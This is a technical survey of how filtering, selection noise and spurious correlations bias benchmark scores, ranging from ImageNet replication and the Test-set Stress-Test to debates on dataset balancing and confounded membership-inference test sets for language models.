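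Li proves that a panel member scores no higher than it would if an outside model had voted in its place, as long as the makers score the same answers that they used for filtering. On BigCodeBench, a programming benchmark, the penalty for a panel of eight was 4.05 points, but only 1.24 points when the models answered again in a different prompt format. Fresh answers removed most of the penalty but not all, as one would expect if the filter selects both questions that a model got wrong by bad luck and questions that it really finds hard.

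When half the panel came from one model family, that family's other models were also at a modest disadvantage. Li also examined the MMLU questions kept in MMLU-Pro after a filter in which Llama-2 models had half the votes. The ranking changes larger than those in comparable subsets were mainly among Llama-2's descendants and models that scored close to guessing. Li did not establish any ranking reversals among the filter models and the systems not derived from them.

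A filter that keeps a model's successes has the opposite effect. *Iris Content Guard* (2026), which presents a system for detecting harmful messages, used two rival models to clean up public test sets. An item stayed if at least one of the two agreed with its label, so the filter removed items that both would probably have got wrong. It removed 891 user requests (16.0%), of which 792 were labelled "harmful", so the balance of the sample changed too. The paper discloses that the two models were also among those compared, and reports scores on the full sets alongside the filtered ones.

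*JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese test of medical safety, keeps only harmful questions that models from at least two of five families refused to answer. Models from those families may then look safer than they are. To check, the paper compares 15 models from these families with three general-purpose models from other families. This comparison can't by itself separate the filter's effect from a real difference in caution between the two groups. Scoring each family only on questions chosen without using its own refusals would come closer to separating them.

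### Selection noise in the remade ImageNet

A noisy measurement can bias a sample even when no model filters the items. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, by following the original procedure as closely as they could. Models scored 11 to 14 points lower on the new set. Recht and colleagues attributed most of the drop to the models' difficulty with slightly harder images, rather than to developers having tuned their models to the old test set for years.

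The researchers had tried to match the difficulty of the two sets. Workers said whether each photograph showed the object named in its label. The researchers then chose new photographs so that the shares of workers who said yes matched those for the old photographs.

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom et al., 2020) pointed out that when only a few workers judge a photograph, the share who accept it depends partly on luck. Suppose ten workers judge each photograph, and that 90% of all workers would accept a clear photograph but only 60% an unclear one. Four fifths of the old photographs are clear, but only half of the new candidates are. Among the photographs that exactly eight of the ten workers accepted, a new one is more likely than an old one to be unclear. If every worker judged these photographs, the average acceptance would be 86% for the old ones and 78%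 for the new ones, even though both groups had 80% acceptance in the data.

After correcting for this bias, Engstrom and colleagues estimated that 3.6 points (± 1.5) of an average drop of 11.7 points (± 1.0) remained unexplained. Most of the apparent failure to generalise came from how the researchers had chosen the new photographs.

### Recovering the score on the original items

If a filter changes only the proportions of easy and hard items, reweighting can undo the effect. Mehrbakhsh, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2023), in *Adversarial Benchmark Evaluation Rectified by Controlling for Difficulty*, built image tests with extra hard items and measured models' accuracy at each of five levels of difficulty. They then averaged these accuracies, weighting each level by its share of items in the original mix. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, one network scored 69.1% on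 the harder test. Reweighting raised this to 76.4%, close to the 76.7% it scored on the original mix.

The method assumes that the items at each level are typical of that level. On a collection of clothing images, the researchers also balanced the types of clothing among the hard items, which broke this assumption. They estimated one network's score at 78.8%, but it was actually 75.0%.

If a benchmark contains only items that a model got wrong, reweighting can't recover the model's original score, because there are no items it got right to reweight. Similarly, *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) points out that a model can improve a lot on questions of a certain difficulty without its score changing, if the benchmark has few or no such questions. It proposes reporting the largest gap between neighbouring levels of difficulty, along with how far the benchmark's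 mix of difficulties is from the intended one.

### The Test-set Stress-Test

Brown and colleagues proposed a way for benchmark makers to find learnable patterns before they release a test. Their Test-set Stress-Test trains a partial-input baseline on the test set itself. The makers split the questions at random into five parts. They train a model on the questions, options and right answers in four parts, without the images or videos, and test it on the fifth. They do this five times, holding out a different part each time, so the model never answers a question it was trained on. The average of the five results is the benchmark's score, and each question also gets its own score.

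The makers then subtract the score that the same model had before this training. The difference estimates how much a model can learn from patterns in the test set. The table gives the results for Qwen2-7B, a small language model. On multiple-choice questions, the score is the average probability the model gave to the right option. On questions with numerical answers, it depends on how close the model's answer was to the right one. The GPT-4o column gives ordinary accuracy on multiple-choice questions without the image.

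| Benchmark | Before training | After training | Difference | GPT-4o without the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 | 34.0% |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 | 44.8% |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 | 46.6% |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 | 52.3% |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 | not reported |

VSI-Bench contains questions about the layout of rooms in videos, and CV-Bench contains questions about objects in images. Generating these questions from templates left strong patterns in them. More than half of VSI-Bench's counting questions have the answer "2". In CV-Bench's questions about which of two objects is closer, books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 questions that include them, while a bookcase is the closer object in none of the 42 that include one.

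MMMU, which covers academic subjects, has no such templates, and training on its other questions didn't help. GPT-4o could still answer about half of MMMU's questions without the images, using knowledge from its earlier training, so a small difference on the stress test doesn't show that a benchmark requires images.

An evaluator who only prompts the model can make the reverse mistake. Before training, the text-only model scored 25.5 on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions and 24.2 on MMStar, whose makers chose questions that require an image, so the two would have seemed about equally sound. Training then added 13.6 points on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions but only 5.4 on MMStar. Evaluators need to measure both what a model already knows and what it can learn from the test's patterns.

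Ordinary models never train on the test answers, but they may train on questions made in the same way. Brown and colleagues generated 10,000 new questions from VSI-Bench's templates and used them to fine-tune LLaVA-Video-7B, a model that answers questions about videos. Its score rose by 20.4 points with the videos (from 36.7 to 57.1) and by 18.8 points without them (from 25.9 to 44.7). A developer who saw only the score with the videos could easily mistake the gain for better spatial reasoning.

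The exact differences are less certain than they appear in the table. The gain on CV-Bench varied between about 13 and 18 points in repeated runs. Counting right answers instead of averaging probabilities changed the MMMU difference from −0.7 to +5.4 points. Questions about the same room can also fall in different parts of the split, but keeping them together only reduced the gain on VSI-Bench from 17.9 to 17.0 points.

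### Pruning, and what it costs

Brown and colleagues also adapted AFLite to remove the questions that their test flags. Their version, Iterative Bias Pruning, deletes in batches the questions that the test scores highest, and rescores the rest after each batch. To evaluate the pruning, they measured the gap between a model's scores with and without the video, and compared it with the gap after deleting the same number of questions at random.

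The largest improvement came from filters the researchers wrote by hand for each type of question. These removed 2,768 of VSI-Bench's 5,130 questions, or 54%. For the fine-tuned LLaVA-Video-7B, the score without the videos fell from 44.7 to 32.0, while the score with them fell from 57.1 to 48.7.

| Version of VSI-Bench | Questions kept | Gap with and without video |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 5,130 | 12.4 |
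| Random deletion of 54% | 2,362 | 12.4 |
| Automated pruning within each question type | 2,360 to 2,362 | 14.1 to 14.7 |
| Hand-written filters | 2,362 | 16.7 |

The random deletions show that the gap widened because of which questions were removed, not how many. But the effect was large only for the two models with the highest original scores without video. Of the other five models tested, one had a slightly narrower gap after pruning. On MMMU, removing 100 questions widened another model's gap from 6.7 to 7.5, which is well within the range for random deletions.

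The pruned benchmark has fewer than half of VSI-Bench's questions, and the mix is different. The hand-written filters removed 85.7% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2.3% of the easy ones. Brown and colleagues therefore released it as a separate test, not a replacement for VSI-Bench. They also warn that pruning can create new patterns in the answers, and they did not rerun the stress test on the pruned version.

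Which questions are deleted also depends heavily on the filter. Besides the language model, Brown and colleagues used a simpler statistical model that predicts answers from features such as an object's typical size. When they used the language model to pick 200 VSI-Bench questions for removal and the simpler model to pick 1,000, only 68 questions were on both lists, compared with about 39 for two random lists of those lengths.

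## The dispute over what a fair test sample is, from 2021

Anyone who edits or filters a test has to decide which patterns don't belong in it. AFLite avoids that decision by deleting whatever is predictable, including patterns that also hold in the world. In 2021 and 2022, several researchers gave different answers about which correlations a fair test may contain.

### No single feature should predict the answer

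Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, proposed the strictest rule. In a task that requires understanding language, they regard every correlation between a simple feature, such as a single word, and the right answer as spurious. A fair test would therefore meet this condition for every feature:

P(answer given the feature) = 1 / number of possible answers

They call a task that meets it a competency problem. Their example is the word "amazing", which appears mostly in positive film reviews. A competent reader knows it can also appear in a negated or sarcastic sentence and doesn't judge a review by that word alone. If the word gives away the answer, a model can score well by knowing how reviewers usually write, without working out what a sentence means.

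The rule leads to a statistical test for artefacts. Suppose a feature occurs in n items, a share p of those items have a particular answer, and the rule predicts a share p₀. The test statistic is:

z = (p − p₀) / √(p₀ × (1 − p₀) / n)

In Sample 1 of the worked example, 90 of the 100 early-stage projects failed, so z for project stage is (0.9 − 0.5) / 0.05 = 8. For a single feature, a value above 2.3 is significant at the 1% level. Testing thousands of features produces some large values by chance, so Gardner and colleagues set a stricter threshold, which is about 5 for the 28,000 different words in SNLI. The value for project stage is above both thresholds.

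The test also detects weak correlations if a feature is common. At a threshold of 5, a feature that occurs in 100 items counts as an artefact if 75% of them have the same answer. For a feature in 10,000 items, 52.5% is enough. In SNLI, the test flagged ordinary words such as "for" and "to", which occur slightly too often in neutral items. To find out whether such words affect a model's predictions, Gardner and colleagues gave a model single words as input. For each label, they compared the 50 words most strongly linked to it with the 50 least linked. The probability the model gave the label was 7.9 to 14.7 percentage points higher for the strongly linked words. They acknowledge that a single word is an unnatural input, so the effect in full sentences could be different.

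They also model how people unintentionally create artefacts. Suppose an evaluator draws early-stage projects from a population where half succeed, but discards a share r of the successes and draws again each time. Failures then make up 1 / (2 − r) of the early-stage projects collected. To reach the 90% share of failures in Sample 1, the evaluator would have to discard eight out of nine successes.

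The same analysis also shows that, under simplifying assumptions, edits to test items remove artefacts if they change the right answer about half the time. In one set of edited yes/no questions, the edits changed the answer in 43% of cases for a typical word, and almost no word still predicted the answer. In a set of edited film reviews, the edits changed the answer every time, and the correlations between words and answers were about as strong as in the originals.

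### What complete balancing would remove

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, replied that Gardner and colleagues' rule is too weak to remove every spurious correlation, and that a rule strong enough to do so would leave nothing to learn. They imagine a training set in which "very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word appears once with each label, so the set satisfies the rule. But a model can still memorise the word pairs, and would then label "not very good" positive because it contains "very good".

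Balancing the pairs too would mean adding each phrase again with the opposite label. The set would then contain "very good" once as positive and once as negative, so no model could learn anything from it. Balancing every combination of words up to the length of the longest text has the same effect on sets of longer texts. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether an intermediate amount of balancing would remove all spurious correlations and still keep enough to learn from.

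Schwartz and Stanovsky also doubt that such balancing is desirable. People rely on default assumptions because most of what a text means goes unstated. When asked who the president of the United States is, people name the current one, although the right answer would be different in a conversation about 2019. Similarly, they assume that someone who receives a gift is happy, which is usually true. A model trained on data that balanced out these regularities would lack knowledge it needs. Schwartz and Stanovsky make an exception for social biases, such as links between occupation and gender, because a default guess about a person can do harm.

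This argument is stronger for training sets than for test sets. A test in which "amazing" is uninformative doesn't erase what a model has learned about the word's usual meaning, but it prevents the model from passing on that alone. Schwartz and Stanovsky accept that balancing removes some spurious correlations and can help models generalise, and they recommend building large test sets. Their word-pair example does expose a weakness in the rule, though, because the rule gives no reason to stop at single words. Gardner and colleagues concede that what counts as a simple feature is somewhat arbitrary.

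Schwartz and Stanovsky suggest including items that have no clear answer and letting models decline to respond. They gave a sentiment model a sentence from an imagined review, whose writer was greatly surprised that a film was not what they had expected. The sentence doesn't reveal whether the surprise was pleasant, but the model called it positive with 99.99% confidence. Interpretation methods ranked "great" or "surprise" among the words that most influenced the model's decision. On a test that accepts only "positive" and "negative", guessing from such words never scores worse than declining to answer.

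### Informative features and irrelevant ones

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that Gardner and colleagues' rule treats very different correlations alike. In the sentence "the pizza was amazing", "pizza" and "amazing" may both correlate with positive reviews. But replacing "pizza" with "movie" leaves the sentiment unchanged, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. Some reviewers probably dislike pizza, but few are likely to use "amazing" as a criticism, so the correlation with "pizza" is much less likely to hold in other sets of reviews.

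A feature is informative if it helps predict the answer. The answer is invariant to a feature if changing that feature alone never changes the answer. Eisenstein wants evaluators to focus on features that are informative even though the answer is invariant to them. Suppose a set of restaurant reviews has the same proportions as the four cells in Sample 1: 45% praise pizza, 45% criticise sushi, 5% criticise pizza and 5% praise sushi. Then 90% of the reviews that mention pizza are positive, although changing the food would never change the sentiment.

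Balancing the foods removes this correlation, but "delicious" would still predict a positive review. To make that word uninformative too, the evaluator would need enough sentences like "the pizza wasn't delicious" for the word to appear equally often in positive and negative reviews. Ordinary reviews are very unlikely to have that balance. Even if they did, the word would still matter to the answer, because deleting "not" or changing the adjective would reverse the sentiment.

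Eisenstein's distinction is harder to apply than Gardner and colleagues' test. An evaluator can measure whether a feature is informative by counting, but has to understand the task to judge whether the answer should be invariant to it. Many cases are also less clear than "pizza". *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) argues that, in language tasks, spurious features are more often ones to which the answer is not invariant. Project stage, which an editor often can't change without changing something else, can be one of these.

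### Representative tests and adversarial ones

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, are more concerned about tests built from the examples that a particular model, the filter model, gets wrong. They point out that developers could aim for different errors from the filter model's instead of fewer errors, for instance by avoiding its training text. Filtering also removes questions that test skills the filter model has mastered, so a new model that lacks those skills loses no marks.

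Bowman and Dahl want test items to come from the same source as the training items and to cover the full range of language used in the task. Readily available text may not cover that range. Questions that people type into a product, for example, reflect what they think the product can do. Bowman and Dahl also want reliable labels, enough items to detect real differences between models, and measures that discourage social bias. Finally, they require a test to have so few artefacts that a model can't approach human scores without the intended skill, so they support experts' edits like those in contrast sets.

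The best argument for adversarial tests is that representative ones stop being useful as models improve. The researchers who assembled the language benchmark SuperGLUE in 2019 had to leave out most of the submitted tasks because BERT already did at least as well on them as a majority vote of human workers. An improvement from 98% to 98.1% removes the same share of a model's errors as one from 80% to 81%, but detecting it takes far more test items. Bowman and Dahl estimate that 500,000 items, each labelled by ten people, would cost more than $1 million. Hard items can distinguish strong models for much less money. Bowman and Dahl accept occasional adversarial competitions alongside ordinary tests, but not in place of them.

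### How the answer depends on the target population

Some of this disagreement is about what the score is for. Gardner and colleagues accept that a system for classifying real film reviews should use the word "amazing", but they want to exclude it from tests of whether a machine understands how language expresses sentiment. The two purposes have different target populations, and a sample that represents one may misrepresent the other.

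In the worked example, half of the early-stage projects and half of the mature ones succeeded. The table shows what happens if stage does predict success. As before, half of the projects are early-stage, and both models have the same accuracy in each cell as they did in the example. The balanced sample has the same number of cases in all four cells, so B always scores 60% on it. B always scores 76% on Sample 1.

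| Early / mature projects that succeed | Artefact-only rule | Model A | Model B | Error in B's score on a balanced sample | Error in B's score on Sample 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 50% | 75% | 60% | 0 | +16 points |
| 30% / 60% | 65% | 75% | 68% | −8 points | +8 points |
| 10% / 90% | 90% | 75% | 76% | −16 points | 0 |

With success rates of 30% and 60%, neither sample is representative. Sample 1 makes B look 8 points better than it is, and the balanced sample makes it look 8 points worse. With rates of 10% and 90%, Sample 1 matches the population exactly, so it is a fair test of overall accuracy, and B really is right slightly more often than A. Stage is then not an artefact in the sense used here, because it predicts success equally well in the sample and in the population. Gardner and colleagues' test can't distinguish these two cases, because z is 8 for the early-stage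 projects in both.

B is still unfair to good early-stage projects in that last population. It predicts success for 10% of early-stage projects, whether or not they go on to succeed, but for 70% of the mature projects that do succeed. A predicts success for 75% of successful projects in both groups. The artefact-only rule has the highest accuracy, at 90%, but never predicts success for an early-stage project.

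Which model is better also depends on how bad each kind of error is. Out of 1,000 projects in the last population, B would miss 180 successes and back 60 failures, while A would miss 125 successes and back 125 failures. If missing a success is more than about 1.2 times as bad as backing a failure, A is the better choice even though B is right more often.

Evaluators therefore need to measure accuracy in each cell as well as overall. A representative sample of 200 would contain only ten early successes, too few to measure accuracy in that cell reliably. Evaluators can collect extra cases from that cell, then reweight the results to calculate the overall score. Bowman and Dahl also recommend separate measurement for social bias, using additional test sets that each cover one kind of bias.

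### Whether biased tests still rank models correctly

Someone choosing between models may not need exact scores if the better model still comes out ahead. The remade ImageNet is the best-known evidence that it usually does. Scores fell on the new photographs, but Recht and colleagues found that the order of the models hardly changed. A straight line predicted the new scores well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points

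A one-point lead on the old test therefore became a lead of about 1.1 points on average. Near the top, the leading model fell to third and the fourth rose to first, but both scored 72.2% after rounding. AlexNet, an early neural network, was 64th on both tests.

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, looked for the same pattern more widely, with over 3,000 trained models. They plotted each model's accuracy on data like its training data against its accuracy on new data, using scales stretched near 0% and 100%. A straight line explained 99.6% of the variation in the new scores on the remade ImageNet and 98.4% on satellite images taken in later years. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) cites a more demanding comparison using a different image collection, ImageNot. Researchers trained six well-known learning algorithms on ImageNot and found that the algorithms improved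 on one another by similar amounts as they had on ImageNet.

The pattern has exceptions. Miller and colleagues also tested models that detect tumours in tissue images. Models with 95% accuracy on images from the hospitals in their training data scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on images from a new hospital. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can even reverse the relation, so that models with higher accuracy on the old data do worse on the new. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) compared accuracy on ImageNet's original labels with accuracy on corrected ones, and found a strong linear relation among the lower-scoring half of the models but a weaker one among the best.

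A close fit across thousands of models is also weak evidence about how two models with similar scores compare. The accuracies in Recht and colleagues' ImageNet experiment ranged from about 21% to 83%, and a line can fit such a range well even if many models with similar scores swap ranks. Developers had trained these models on much the same data, so the models may have relied on the same artefacts to a similar extent. A model like B, which relies unusually heavily on one artefact, could lie far from the line.

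The new data may also contain the same artefact as the old. Recht and colleagues copied ImageNet's original procedure, so their test set probably inherited many of its artefacts. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes how Olawale Salaudeen and Sanmi Koyejo extend this argument. They consider a benchmark unsuitable for testing resistance to spurious correlations if models that are more accurate on the old data are also more accurate on the new data, because models that use every correlation in the training data then still do well. Their example is a model that recognised collapsed lungs by the chest tubes used to treat them. If the new X-rays also come mostly from patients who already have tubes, the model will pass the test and then miss collapsed lungs in untreated patients.

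### OODSelect: searching for cases where the relation reverses

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched for such failures inside test sets where the overall relation was positive. Their method, OODSelect, works as follows:

1. Train hundreds or thousands of models on the same data, and measure each one's accuracy on held-out data from the same source.
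2. Run the models on test items from a new source and record which items each model gets right.
3. Choose how many of these items to keep, and search for the subset of that size on which accuracy has the lowest correlation with accuracy on the old data.
4. Check the correlation on models that played no part in the search.

There are too many subsets to try them all, so the search gives each item a weight between 0 and 1. It gradually adjusts the weights to lower the correlation, with a penalty if they don't add up to the chosen subset size. The table shows the largest subsets on which the correlation was −0.3 or lower.

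| New test data | Task | Items | Largest such subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | Is anything abnormal? | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| CivilComments | Is an online comment toxic? | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Camelyon, hospital 5 | Does the tissue contain a tumour? | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS | Which of five objects is shown? | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Camelyon, hospital 4 | Does the tissue contain a tumour? | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
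| Terra Incognita | Which animal is shown? | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| PACS | Which object does a sketch show? | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

The correlation between models' performance at the original hospitals and their performance on the new chest X-rays was 0.86 over the full set. On the subset of 55,000 images it was −0.60, so models that did better at the original hospitals tended to do worse on most of the new images. The overall correlation was positive because those models did so much better on the remaining 23%.

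One objection is that such a search could make almost any model look bad. Bowman and Dahl note that anyone can build an unreasonable test for an imperfect model by including only examples it gets wrong. A search can also easily reverse the ranking of models A and B. In the original population, A scores 75% and B scores 60%. If their errors within each cell are unrelated, A alone is right on 30% of the projects and B alone is right on 15%. Deleting slightly more than half of the projects that only A got right puts B ahead on the remaining 85% of the test set.

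That reversal would not carry over to other models. If the deletions were random among the projects that only A got right, two new models with the same accuracies in each cell, but unrelated errors, would score about 75% and 64% on the remaining projects. This is why the fourth step matters. In Salaudeen and colleagues' experiments, the reversal did carry over to models that the search had not used, and on the chest X-rays it held, though less strongly, for those with a different type of architecture. Random subsets kept the positive correlation, and the correlation was near zero on the items that models most often got wrong, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the result. The search found very little in PACS, so it doesn't always succeed.

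These checks show that models trained on the same data fail in similar ways on many of the same items, but not that a spurious feature is responsible. Mislabelled items could contribute, since a better model is more likely to give the true answer and be marked wrong. Wrong labels could hardly account for 77% of the X-rays, but they might matter in a smaller subset. The X-ray subset differed from the full set in, for example, patients' sex and race and how common certain conditions of the lining around the lungs were. When the researchers used AI models to describe what the selected items in other datasets had in common, the results were inconsistent. In the abstract of the version published at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, Salaudeen and colleagues wrote that averaging "can" produce the positive relation, where the preprint had said "often".

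The subsets are better suited to diagnosis than to ranking. Salaudeen and colleagues recommend using the large ones as evaluation targets, but the search chose items because stronger models did badly on them, so a ranking on those items alone would also be biased. This pattern may not hold for other kinds of model. When the researchers tested image-and-text models with no specific training for these tasks, accuracy on the old data and on the selected items rose together, with correlations between 0.62 and 1.00. They warn against taking this as a sign of robustness, because both sets may have been new to these models, or both may have been in their training data.

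An average can hide a reversal regardless of the search. Some researchers argue that a correlation isn't spurious if it holds across the new data as a whole. Salaudeen and colleagues reply that it can still harm the cases that don't fit it. In the population where 10% of early-stage and 90% of mature projects succeed, B scores higher than A overall but does far worse on the early-stage projects that succeed.

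### Benchmarks for spurious correlations that disagree

Researchers have also built benchmarks to compare training methods meant to stop models from relying on spurious correlations. These benchmarks usually rank methods by accuracy in the worst cell. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) compared published results and found that the rankings often conflict. The best method on Waterbirds, an image benchmark where the background is a misleading clue to the kind of bird, was the second worst on NICO++, another image benchmark.

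They propose three criteria for a valid benchmark:

- Ordinary training should leave a model much less accurate in some cells than in others.
- Different training methods should get different worst-cell scores.
- The benchmark should rank methods much as similar benchmarks do, and agree less with dissimilar ones.

The third criterion requires a way to measure similarity. Bell and colleagues train one model normally and another on reweighted data. They then compare the probabilities that the two models give to the right answers in the worst cell:

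K = log (probability under the reweighted model / probability under the ordinary model)

A high K means that the spurious correlation is a large part of what makes the task hard. K was 2.39 for CelebA (celebrity photographs), 1.32 for Waterbirds and −0.47 for NICO++. Results on Waterbirds and NICO++ may therefore conflict because the two benchmarks measure different things. ImageNetBG, an image benchmark, failed all three criteria. An ordinary model's accuracy varied so little between the benchmark's cells that no cell was meaningfully worse than the rest. MultiNLI met the first two criteria but not the third, which Bell and colleagues blame on its use for a purpose its makers never intended.

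The third criterion is the least reliable, because benchmarks can agree with one another and still share a flaw. Waterbirds and Citybirds tied for the highest score on it. Bell and colleagues made Citybirds as a check, by copying Waterbirds with different backgrounds. The agreement between the two supports the measure, but it probably also raised both scores.

Using these criteria to choose a method brought modest gains. The method with the best average over valid benchmarks differed from the one with the best average over all benchmarks, and beat it on six of nine datasets, by 0.2 to 4.1 points. Choosing the method that did best on the benchmark with the closest K gave the best result, or tied for it, on five of eight datasets. Both approaches require a record of which cell each case belongs to, so they can't help with an artefact that nobody has noticed.

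## Detectors tested on examples from two different sources, from 2023

A detector checks whether something is present, such as a lie or a copied text. Evaluators often take examples with it from one source and examples without it from another, as in the early collections of COVID-19 X-rays, and credit the detector for telling them apart. From 2023, researchers used the same design to test methods for identifying which texts a language model had trained on.

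### Telling whether a text was in the training data

Membership inference is the task of deciding whether a particular text was in a model's training data. Researchers call the texts that were in it members and all others non-members. They call the methods attacks because a successful one can reveal private data. Copyright holders want to use these attacks to show that a company trained a model on their books, and evaluators want to use them to check whether benchmark questions leaked into the training data.

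Most attacks use a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts each next word in a text. Training lowers the loss on the training texts, so a low loss suggests that a text was among them. But a model also has a low loss on ordinary phrases in texts it has never seen, so attacks try to correct for this. Some subtract a second model's loss on the same text, and others divide the loss by the text's compressed size. An attack called Min-K% uses only the words to which the model gave the lowest probabilities.

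An attack's true positive rate, or sensitivity, is the share of members that it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of non-members that it flags. An attack that flags 432 of 1,000 members and 50 of 1,000 non-members has a true positive rate of 43.2% at a false positive rate of 5%. Evaluators often fix the false positive rate at 1% or 5%, because an accusation of using someone's data is weak if it relies on a method that often flags non-members. They also report the AUROC, which here is the probability that an attack ranks a random member above a random non-member.

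Companies rarely publish their training data, so evaluators have had to guess which texts are members. WikiMIA, a test set from 2023, labels texts by date. Its members come from Wikipedia pages about events from before 2017, and its non-members from pages from after the start of 2023. A model trained between those dates was probably trained on the older pages and can't have been trained on the newer ones. The labels are therefore mostly right, but the period a text comes from is an artefact, because a detector can predict the label from it alone.

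Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, measured how well members can be identified from the text alone. They used blind baselines, which are methods that don't use the model being audited. One looked for dates in the text and called the text a member if the latest date was before 2023. It identified 52.3% of WikiMIA's members at a false positive rate of 5%, while the best published attack identified 43.2%. A classifier that counted words, trained on 80% of the texts and tested on the rest, identified 94.7%. Das and colleagues then tried blind methods on seven more test sets.

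| Test set | Measure | Best published attack | Blind method |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | True positives at 5% false positives | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA | AUROC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Temporal Wikipedia | AUROC | 0.796 | 0.799 |
| Temporal arXiv | AUROC | 0.745 | 0.753 |
| arXiv, all earlier papers against one month | True positives at 1% false positives | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| arXiv, one month against the next | True positives at 1% false positives | 2.5% | 2.7% |
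| LAION-MI | True positives at 1% false positives | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| Project Gutenberg | True positives at 1% false positives | 18.8% | 55.1% |

The blind methods outscored the attacks on all eight, though by less than one percentage point on three. On BookMIA, a set of passages from books, the word counter may have recognised characters' names. When no author appeared in both its training and its test passages, its AUROC fell to 0.803, below the attack's but still far above chance. The word counter also had the advantage of training on labelled members and non-members, which many attacks don't do.

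But a blind method can cast doubt on a test even if it scores lower than the attack. If the blind method can separate members from non-members without using the model, the attack's score on the same test is not evidence that the attack extracted anything from the model, though it may have.

Other experiments looked at what the attacks themselves respond to. Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Dataset Inference*, gave Min-K% older Wikipedia articles that the model had not trained on, along with articles from after 2023. All of them were non-members, but the attack still separated the old from the new. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, kept the source of the members the same and changed the non-members. With Wikipedia articles from the same period as the members, the best attack had an AUROC of 0.579. With articles from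 August 2023 or later, it had 0.796. (This second version is the "Temporal Wikipedia" set in the table, which they built to demonstrate the effect of dates.)

### Why closer matching left differences behind

The makers of later test sets knew about the problem with dates and tried to reduce it. One set, made of scientific papers from arXiv, took its non-members from March 2023, immediately after the training data ended, but its members from any earlier time. A paper that cites nothing recent is probably old, and so probably a member. Das and colleagues guessed "member" whenever a paper cited only work from before 2022, and correctly identified 10.6% of the members with no false positives.

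The next version compared papers from February 2023 with papers from March 2023. Papers from March were about 25 times as likely to contain "GPT-4" or a label from a large computer vision conference's template, because OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March and the conference had its submission deadline on 8 March. Signs of a February paper were weaker, so the blind method found only 2.7% of members at a false positive rate of 1%, compared with 1% for guessing. The best attack did no better, at 2.5%.

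LAION-MI, a set of captioned images, matches members and non-members on average. Its makers took non-members from a similar collection in other languages, translated the captions into English, and kept a selection that a classifier could not easily distinguish from the members. But 0.3% of the members' captions contained a special space character that the translation program could not produce, so no non-member had one. Such a rare clue hardly affects the average, but a caption that contains it is almost certainly a member. By combining many rare clues, Das and colleagues identified 8.9% of members at a false positive rate of 1%.

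The Project Gutenberg set contains old books from a free online library. Its makers chose members and non-members with similar publication years, between 1850 and 1910, but the non-members were added to the library later, after it had changed the standard text at the start of each file. For example, some links ended in ".html" instead of ".htm". Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *SoK: Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs are Rushing Nowhere*, cut the first and last tenth of each book to remove such text. A word counter still had an AUROC of 0.89, partly because the books added later contained fewer racial slurs.

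### What remained of the attacks on random splits

The Pile, a large public collection of text, has a randomly selected test set, and developers have trained several open models on the rest. Members and non-members therefore differ only by chance. Meeus and colleagues confirmed this with their word counter, which had AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.55 on seven kinds of text from the Pile.

Duan and colleagues ran five attacks on models trained on the Pile, with up to 12 billion parameters. No AUROC exceeded 0.6 except on code from GitHub, and most were close to 0.5. Maini and colleagues likewise found that Min-K% dropped from almost 0.7 on WikiMIA to almost 0.5 on a random split of Wikipedia. Duan and colleagues give two reasons for the poor results. Developers train language models on huge collections and use most texts only about once, so a single text has little effect on the model. Members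 and non-members also overlap, because texts share quotations and stock phrases. On average, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in the Wikipedia non-members also occur in the training data.

Removing non-members that overlap with the training data can bring the confound back. The table compares AUROCs for the simplest attack, which uses only the loss of a model with 12 billion parameters, and Meeus and colleagues' word counter. The mild filter drops non-members that share more than 80% of their 13-word sequences with the training data, and the strict filter drops those that share more than 20% of their seven-word sequences.

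| Source of the texts | Attack, mild filter | Word counter, mild filter | Attack, strict filter | Word counter, strict filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| PubMed Central | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| arXiv | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| GitHub | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.88 | 0.86 |

The attack's score rises almost exactly where the word counter's does. Its success on GitHub code is weak evidence that it detects membership, because counting words works equally well there. Code is so repetitive that even the mild filter leaves mostly unusual files among the non-members, while the members are not filtered. Duan and colleagues used the strict filter only to study the effect of overlap, and they advise against using it to build benchmarks.

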